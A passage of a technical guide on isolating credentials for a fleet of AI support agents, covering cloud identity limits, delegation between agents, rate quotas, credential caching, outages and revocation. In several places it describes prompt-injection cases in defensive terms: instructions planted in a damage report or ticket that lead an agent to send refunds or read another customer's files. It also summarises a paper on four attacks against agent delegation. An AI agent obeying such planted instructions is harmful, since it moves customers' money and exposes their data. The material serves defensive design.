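| AWS role | 1,000 per account by default, 10,000 at most | 25 minutes, or just over 4 hours |
| AWS Pod Identity association | 5,000 per cluster | About 2 hours |
| Microsoft agent identity | 250 per blueprint for some outside platforms | About 6 minutes |

Deleting associations promptly would keep the shop within AWS's limits, but new ones can take several seconds to take effect. AWS advises against creating them when a service has to respond reliably, which rules out creating one as each customer arrives.

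Microsoft's cloud has a separate kind of identity for agents, which administrators create from a template called a *blueprint*. Microsoft says the limit of 250 per blueprint applies to other companies' platforms that act with their own permissions instead of a user's. Four hundred sessions would need two blueprints even with perfect clean-up.

Automatic clean-up is much too slow for identities that last ten minutes. entradiff, an independent site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes a preview policy that disables an unused agent identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455. Separate identities can also share a weakness. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) points out that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can use every identity made from it.

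Google Cloud gives each deployed agent an identity. *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* says this identity lasts only as long as the agent, so it needs no separate clean-up. The identity's name is based on where the agent is hosted, which suggests that all sessions of one agent share the same identity. According to Google Cloud, different workloads don't share an agent identity by default, and the audit log records both the agent and the user who delegated the work. This is a good default, but the shop's 200 ticket readers would still share one identity.

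A combination is probably best for the shop. Each type of agent gets its own service account, so the broker can verify the type from the pod's token. Each allowed call then gets a temporary, labeled session of a tool role. This separates individual calls with only a handful of permanent identities. The main weakness is that the separation between customers depends on the broker.

### A gap analysis of delegation between agents

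Shared credentials are harder to control when agents start other agents. Suppose a refund agent asks a helper agent to summarize a damage report. If the helper receives the refund agent's credential, an instruction planted in the report could cause the helper to send money. If the helper can only read that report, the instruction can do little directly, though the helper's summary might still mislead the refund agent.

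*Delegation Without Trust* examines how well existing software limits such helpers. It assumes an attacker completely controls the model's output and considers whether the agent can still exceed the authority it was given. The paper derives eight requirements from four attacks: manipulating an authorized agent, replaying a stolen token, gaining extra permissions and taking over a helper.

It then applies them to four systems. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are software frameworks for building agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorization specification. The three frameworks met none of the eight requirements by default. The table shows the results for MCP, along with the number of standards, out of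 nine reviewed, that the paper credits with fully providing each requirement:

| Requirement | MCP by default | Standards that fully provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Each step traces back to a human's grant | Partial | 3 |
| Each delegation can only narrow permissions | No | 2 |
| A token works only for its own workload | Partial | 3 |
| Credentials are short-lived | Yes | 5 |
| Keys rotate automatically | Partial | 1 |
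| Revocation reaches every enforcement point promptly | Partial | 0 |
| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | No | 0 |
| Software outside the model enforces decisions | Partial | 3 |

The paper's main criticism is that nobody has combined the standards for delegation between agents. The table also shows that none of the nine standards fully covers revocation or audit, so even a company that adopted all of them would have to build those parts itself.

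None of the frameworks is presented as an authorization system, and developers can add one, which makes their results less damning. But a company that installs a framework without adding one gets no protection of this kind. The paper cites a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which found that LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit don't recheck each call's actual arguments by default. The MCP results are less certain because they come from reading a specification, and because the paper's two tables conflict on MCP's rotation, revocation and logging.

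Real MCP servers may be less secure than the specification. The paper cites a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live servers, which found that over 40% offered tools without any authentication. All 119 servers they tested that used OAuth, a standard for delegated access, had at least one flaw.

The researchers also built the token-binding broker mentioned earlier, which gives each helper a narrower token. The broker has about 160 lines of code. It blocked all four attacks, withstood 11 further attacks on its design and rejected 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised helper could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 under a shared credential.

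The size of that difference depends on the invented environment. A helper with permission for one or two actions can perform only those, however many others exist, so the simulation mainly confirms that the code enforces the tokens. The more useful finding is that adding tools makes a shared credential more dangerous but doesn't affect a narrow one. Even with this broker, a stolen token works if the thief can also present the victim's workload identity.

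Two VotalAI employees wrote the paper, which presents LLM Shield, a product the company sells, as a practical version of the same principles. The results come from a separate program that they haven't released, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. They also haven't connected the broker to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model. These limits make the broker's perfect scores weak evidence of how a commercial product would perform, but they don't undermine the finding about missing defaults, which anyone can check in the frameworks' public code.

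### When sharing is defensible

Sharing an identity adds no unneeded access if every session needs exactly the same permissions on the same data. For example, the shop's agents could all use one identity to read its product manuals. If one of them read the wrong manual, the shop would have little need to know which agent it was.

The 200 ticket readers can also share a service account, because they do the same job and the broker restricts each call to one ticket. Without that restriction, sharing would be unsafe because the readers use the same tool but need different customers' files. The broker's own identity is similarly defensible if the broker narrows and labels each credential and the decision point keeps a separate log.

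A shared identity is much harder to justify for the refund queue. The agents there can move money, most of the fleet has no reason to use the queue, and after a false refund the shop needs to know which session sent it. Agents that work for different companies shouldn't share an identity at all, since a mistake by one agent could expose another company's data.

Sharing an instance principal can be justified for a while when a small team runs one type of agent on a single machine, because separate identities would add work but little protection. This no longer holds once someone adds a second type of agent with different permissions. That is also when the machine's role is most likely to gain permissions without anyone reviewing them.

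## Rate limits, caching, outages and revocation in a shared fleet

Opening a temporary AWS session for each tool call separates the shop's agents well, but each session requires a request to the token service. Cloud providers limit how many of these requests a customer can make, and if a request fails, so does its tool call. All 400 agent sessions get their access through the same broker, so a fault there can stop the whole fleet.

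### How many requests the fleet makes

With a new credential for every call, the load is:

400 sessions × 6 calls a minute ÷ 60 = 40 requests a second

The broker could instead keep each credential and reuse it for 15 minutes. The sessions need 640 combinations of session and tool, so the load would fall to:

640 ÷ 900 seconds ≈ 0.7 requests a second

In practice the rate would be nearer 1.1 requests a second, because the average session lasts only ten minutes and each new session needs its own credentials. A restart is the worst case. If the broker loses its stored credentials and replaces all 640 within five seconds, it makes 128 requests a second.

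AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's *Managed identities for Azure resources frequently asked questions* give these default quotas:

| Service | Quota | Counted per | 40 requests a second | 640 requests in five seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS token service, assuming a role | 600 a second | Account and region | Fits | Fits |
| Google token exchange | 6,000 a minute | Project | Fits | Fits |
| Google, credentials for service accounts | 60,000 a minute | Project | Fits | Fits |
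| Azure metadata service, managed identity tokens | 20 a second, and 5 at once | Machine | Needs at least two machines | Needs at least seven machines |

A quota's time period matters as well as its size. The restart's 128 requests a second exceed the average of 100 a second that Google's exchange quota allows, but the quota is set per minute, and the restart uses only 640 of the 6,000 requests allowed in that minute. According to Google Cloud's *Quotas and system limits*, per-minute quotas reset every minute and all the applications in a project share them.

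On AWS, several operations share the quota of 600 requests, including the `get-caller-identity` command that the shop used to check its migration. When a program assumes a role in another account, AWS counts the request only against the caller's account. The shop can therefore give its broker a separate AWS account, so that other teams' programs can't exhaust the broker's quota.

The limit of 600 covers requests made with AWS credentials. AWS doesn't list the operation that exchanges a pod's token directly for a role, so the same limit may not apply to it. Tencent Cloud, another provider, allows 600 requests a second for assuming a role but only 80 for the direct exchange, fewer than the shop's restart would generate. If the broker uses its pod token only to get an initial role, and uses that role to assume the tool roles, nearly all its requests count toward AWS's documented limit of 600.

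*AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity WHAT?!*, by the security company Jit, describes direct exchanges of GitHub tokens for AWS credentials that failed when Jit's build tools made many at once. Jit blames AWS's limit on parallel requests and a short timeout at GitHub. According to AWS, such failures can also happen when a token issuer marks its public keys as not cacheable, because AWS may then have to fetch the keys for every exchange, and the issuer may refuse so many requests.

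A company can estimate when it will outgrow a quota. If each session makes six calls a minute and gets a new credential for each call, AWS's quota would run out at 6,000 sessions and Google's exchange quota at 1,000. If sessions reuse credentials for 15 minutes and use the shop's average of 1.6 tools each, those figures rise to about 340,000 and 56,000.

The shop therefore doesn't need to reuse credentials to stay within AWS's quota. Speed is a stronger reason to reuse them, since He and Yu's broker took a median of 46.7 milliseconds to obtain one. Staying within the quota also doesn't guarantee that AWS will accept a request, because it often applies several limits to the same request. The shop shouldn't plan on a higher quota either, because AWS's guidance is inconsistent. According to its quota documentation, customers can ask support for an increase, but *How do I resolve API throttling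 or "Rate exceeded" errors* states that they can't increase rate quotas.

Metadata services have separate limits. AWS says it allows each network interface 1,024 packets a second to local addresses, including those for name lookups and clock synchronization. AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance* recommends keeping a credential until it is close to expiry instead of fetching one for every transaction. Azure's limit is 20 requests a second, and a broker on one machine that requested a token for each of the fleet's calls would make 40.

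### Reusing a credential safely

A *cache* is a store of credentials that the broker can use again. The *cache key* is the set of facts under which the broker files a credential, and the broker may reuse the credential only if all of them match the new call:

cache key = (agent session, user, tool, resource, policy version)

Suppose the broker caches credentials by role name alone. Session 117 reads the photo on ticket 5123, and the broker stores the credential under `attachment-role`. Session 118 then requests the photo on another customer's ticket, 5124. The broker reuses the stored credential, and AWS refuses the read because its session policy covers only ticket 5123.

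No data has leaked yet, but the error comes and goes depending on which session made the first call, and a developer in a hurry may well remove the session policy to stop it. Every read then works, but any session can read any customer's files, and AWS logs the reads under session 117.

The mistake is more dangerous if the broker checks its cache before requesting a policy decision. An attacker could plant an instruction in session 118 to read the photo on ticket 5123. The cached credential covers exactly that file, so the read would succeed.

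Each part of the key prevents a different error:

| Missing from the key | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Agent session | AWS logs one session's actions under another's name |
| User | A session that passes to another customer keeps the first customer's access |
| Tool | The broker uses a credential with the wrong permissions |
| Resource | A credential for one ticket serves another, or someone widens it to cover both |
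| Policy version | A stricter policy has no effect on stored credentials until they expire |

Even when all five match, the decision point has to evaluate the policy again. A stored credential shows only that an earlier call was allowed, and since then the customer may have closed the ticket or the shop may have stopped the agent. Storing decisions would also save little time. Hartman sets a target of under ten milliseconds for an automatic approval, and AgentCap's checks took well under one millisecond.

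Reusing a credential makes the audit trail less exact. The credential keeps the session name the broker gave it for the first call, so AWS logs later reads under the first decision's identifier. The source identity still shows the right agent session, but an investigator has to match each read to its decision by file and time. The 30-second time condition also has to be longer, or the credential will stop working before the broker can reuse it.

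The broker also becomes a more valuable target for attackers, since it may hold hundreds of working credentials at once. It should store them only in memory, as Microsoft advises for secrets in general, and delete them when the session ends.

A sensible compromise for the shop is to reuse credentials for reading attachments and orders but obtain a new one for each message to the refund queue. The reads account for 600 of the 640 combinations and generate about 0.7 requests a second. The refund agents make 240 calls a minute in total, so they would add at most four requests a second, even if every call were a refund.

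### Renewals, retries and clocks

A broker that replaces all 640 credentials as soon as it restarts obtains them without waiting for the policy to allow calls that need them. If it requests each credential only when the policy allows a call that needs it, most of the burst of requests disappears, because the whole fleet makes only 40 calls a second. A smaller burst may remain if calls have piled up during the restart.

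Credentials issued together expire together, so the same burst could return every 15 minutes. The broker can avoid this by choosing a random renewal time for each credential, say between 10 and 13 minutes after issue, then replacing the credential at the next allowed call. Renewing 640 credentials over three minutes takes about 3.6 requests a second.

When the token service refuses a request because of a limit, retrying at once makes matters worse. Microsoft notes that all requests count toward the limit, including retries. The usual remedy is to double the maximum wait after each failure and choose a random wait up to that maximum, so that clients don't all return at the same moment:

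maximum wait before retry *n* = 1 second × 2ⁿ⁻¹

Four retries then wait at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds in total. A fifth could raise that to 31 seconds, but the shop's refund rule requires an approved call to start within 30 seconds. The broker should stop after the fourth retry and let the agent code request a new decision.

Software has to recognize a rate-limit refusal to handle it correctly, and the error code varies by service. AWS's token service returns 400, its metadata service can return 503, and Azure's metadata service returns 429. A bug report from Apache Hadoop, open-source software for processing large datasets, describes a storage component that retried only errors numbered 500 and above. When several processes on one Azure machine exceeded the limit, the component didn't retry the 429 errors, and jobs became unstable.

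A few quick retries may not be enough when many programs share an account. Red Hat recorded installation failures across many automated jobs on AWS, where the installer gave up after three attempts with the message "Rate exceeded". The limit applied to AWS's identity management service, which is separate from the token service.

The broker can safely retry a credential request, but retrying a refund could issue it twice, since the first attempt may have gone through despite an error. The broker also shouldn't retry a call that the policy has denied.

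Clock differences matter more as lifetimes get shorter. The broker sets the 30-second time condition by its own clock, but AWS checks it by AWS's clock. If the broker's clock is 20 seconds slow, the credential works for only ten seconds, and if the clock is 30 seconds slow, the credential never works. A clock that runs a minute fast triples the usable time to 90 seconds. The shop should synchronize its clocks and raise an alarm at a difference of a few seconds. The broker should also stop using a stored credential early:

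last safe start = expiry time − longest expected call − largest clock difference

Some jobs run longer than their credentials last. The shop can request a 45-minute credential for its 40-minute export, but a slow database might stretch the job to an hour. Dividing the export into batches, each with its own policy decision and credential, is safer. The job then has to record its progress, because a later batch may fail or the policy may deny it. Hartman likewise makes credentials non-renewable, so an agent that needs more time has to prove its identity again.

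### One looping agent and a shared quota

Suppose a bug makes session 117 retry a failed read without pausing. The session runs four copies of the call at once, each 20 times a second, and the broker requests a new credential for every attempt. This adds 80 requests a second to the fleet's normal 40.

A rate of 120 requests a second is within AWS's quota. On Google Cloud, it would use up the quota of 6,000 exchanges a minute in 50 seconds, and Google would refuse every agent's exchanges for the last ten seconds of each minute. Google couldn't block only session 117, because all the requests come from the broker. On AWS, the bug would have to add about 560 requests a second to have the same effect, which is still possible if the agent can start many calls in parallel.

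The broker can identify which session each request comes from, so it can limit each session's call rate. A session normally makes six calls a minute. If the broker allows 12, the fleet can't make more than 4,800 a minute, which is within Google's quota even if every session loops. The decision point should apply the same limit, or a looping agent could overload the decision point with calls that never reach the broker.

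When a session reaches its limit, the agent code should wait before it calls the model again. If it passes the error to the model without waiting, the model may immediately generate the same call, and the shop pays for the extra model time.

Per-session limits don't stop someone who opens hundreds of tickets, since each new session has its own allowance. The shop also needs a per-customer limit. Neither limit protects the quota from other programs in the same cloud project, so the broker should have a project to itself.

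### When part of the chain is down

During an outage, the shop can refuse all calls or continue with credentials that haven't expired. Hartman mostly chooses refusal. In his draft, the system issues no new credentials if the decision point, the delivery point, the store of long-lived credentials or the audit log fails. If only the human approval service fails, the system still allows low-risk requests and denies the rest. Under that rule, the shop could still make refunds up to $100, but the decision point would deny larger ones.

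Refusing everything is the safest choice for data and money, but it also leaves customers without help when a harmless read would have been enough. The shop could choose by tool:

| What is down | Reading attachments | Querying orders | Writing refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's token service | Continue with unexpired credentials | Continue with unexpired credentials | Refuse |
| Broker | Continue if the executor already has a credential | Continue if the executor already has a credential | Refuse |
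| Policy decision point | Continue only for files that the session has already read | Refuse | Refuse |
| Audit log | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The first two rows add little risk because the decision point still checks every call. Refunds stop because each one needs a new credential.

Continuing without the decision point is harder to defend, because an attacker could switch off the policy by overloading the decision point. The exception in the table is tolerable because an agent can at most reread a file that the policy has already let it read. A company with more sensitive attachments should refuse those calls as well.

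Unexpired credentials also don't last long. If their ages are evenly spread, two-thirds of the 15-minute credentials expire during a ten-minute outage. In a support forum post, *Occasionally receiving errored request from Managed Identity end points to receive token*, an Azure customer describes occasional failures that each caused 10 to 20 minutes of downtime (Keene, 2025). The post doesn't establish the cause or how common the problem is, but a 20-minute outage would outlast every credential in the shop's cache.

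AWS recommends its regional token services over the single global one, partly for redundancy. The shop could configure a second region as a fallback. Each region has its own quota, so switching regions wouldn't reduce the number of requests the broker can make.

If the cluster's API server fails, it can't issue new pod tokens, but existing ones work until they expire. The broker can keep exchanging its token, which lasts an hour. The agents lose access to Claude sooner, because with the ten-minute pod tokens recommended earlier, the last Claude token expires at most 20 minutes after the failure.

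The organization should decide how to handle an outage before one happens. Hartman sees a high risk that managers under pressure will create undocumented ways around the broker. His alternative is an emergency procedure that two people have to authorize. It skips the decision point but still writes to the audit log, ends after 30 minutes by default and requires a review afterwards. If the procedure depends on a long-lived key, the key must be stored where the agent pods can't reach it.

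### What each cloud can cancel early

Expiry is automatic, but 15 minutes is a long time to wait when an agent is sending false refunds. Clouds generally don't let an administrator recall a single credential. They do let the administrator remove the permissions behind it:

| Credential | What an administrator can do before it expires | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| AWS node role | Deny all the role's sessions opened before a chosen time | All 400 agent sessions |
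| AWS tool-role session with a source identity | Deny requests with that source identity | One agent session |
| Google access token for a service account | Disable the service account | Everything that uses the account |
| Azure managed identity token | Remove the identity's role | Everything that uses the identity |
| Oracle instance principal | Remove the machine from its dynamic group | All 20 agent sessions on the machine |

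Canceling a shared principal's sessions is a poor way to stop one agent. If the shop still used the node role and denied all its earlier sessions, AWS would refuse requests from every agent until its machine received new credentials. The faulty agent would also get new credentials and could continue. To keep it out, the shop would have to keep the role blocked for every agent. The Claude service account has the same problem, since all 40 agent pods use it.

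On Azure, the delay before access ends depends heavily on how it is revoked. Microsoft says Azure caches managed identity tokens for around 24 hours, and nobody can force an early refresh. Deleting the identity prevents new tokens, but some services keep accepting existing ones until they expire. Removing a role takes effect within ten minutes, or several hours if the identity got the role through a group, according to Microsoft. The difference arises, according to a 2018 Microsoft post, because Azure caches the token but still checks directly assigned roles when the token is used.

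The shop should therefore assign roles directly to an Azure identity and remove those roles in an emergency, instead of relying on deletion.

Google's tokens expire after an hour by default, but an administrator can extend this to 12 hours for chosen service accounts, which makes a stolen token much more dangerous. Google also has deny policies, which block an identity from certain actions regardless of its other permissions. Google allows only five changes to these policies per minute in each project, so blocking 40 identities one at a time would take about eight minutes. A single policy can hold up to 500 rules, so the shop should block them all in one change.

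Hartman argues that some delay is unavoidable when services cache authorization decisions. His draft also calls for the delivery point to revoke credentials "immediately" after a warning sign, which is realistic only if the broker checks each use of the credential. If an agent already has an AWS credential, marking it revoked in the broker's records doesn't stop AWS from accepting it.

The shop should test how long revocation takes in its own accounts rather than rely on the published times. A tester can open a labeled session, read a test file once a second, and block the session while the reads continue. The tester should record both the first refusal and the last successful read, because a change can reach some of the cloud's servers before others.

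### Stopping one agent

Suppose the shop discovers that session 117 is following a planted instruction. The shop's own controls act fastest, so it should start there:

1. **Deny the session at the decision point.** This stops new approvals for all its tools, including those outside AWS. The shop also cancels the approvals that the session hasn't used yet.
2. **Delete its stored credentials.** The broker removes every cache entry for session 117. The executors stop its calls in progress and close its database connections.
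3. **Block its labeled sessions in AWS.** An administrator adds a denial to all three tool roles, including the order-table role in the second account.
4. **Check the logs.** An investigator lists every credential that the session received and everything anyone did with them.

If the shop deleted the credentials first, the agent's next allowed call would put a new one in the cache.

The denial in step 3 uses the source identity that the broker set:

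```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "aws:SourceIdentity": "session-117" }
  }
}
```

This step is unnecessary if nobody has copied a credential, but the shop can't know that yet. The denial has to stay in place until the session's last credential expires.

If an intruder controls the pod, they can claim to be any of its ten sessions, so the shop should deny all ten and delete the pod. It should also put ticket 5123 on hold. Otherwise, its software may start a new session for the customer, and the new agent will read the same planted instruction.

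AWS's log records can arrive several minutes late, so the investigator should check again after the last credential has expired. If AWS allowed an action after the block took effect, the agent probably had some other access, such as an old key. The investigator also has to check the refund queue, because blocking a session doesn't remove the messages it has already sent. The payment program has to reject those messages, and it can do so only if it checks that each approval is still in force.
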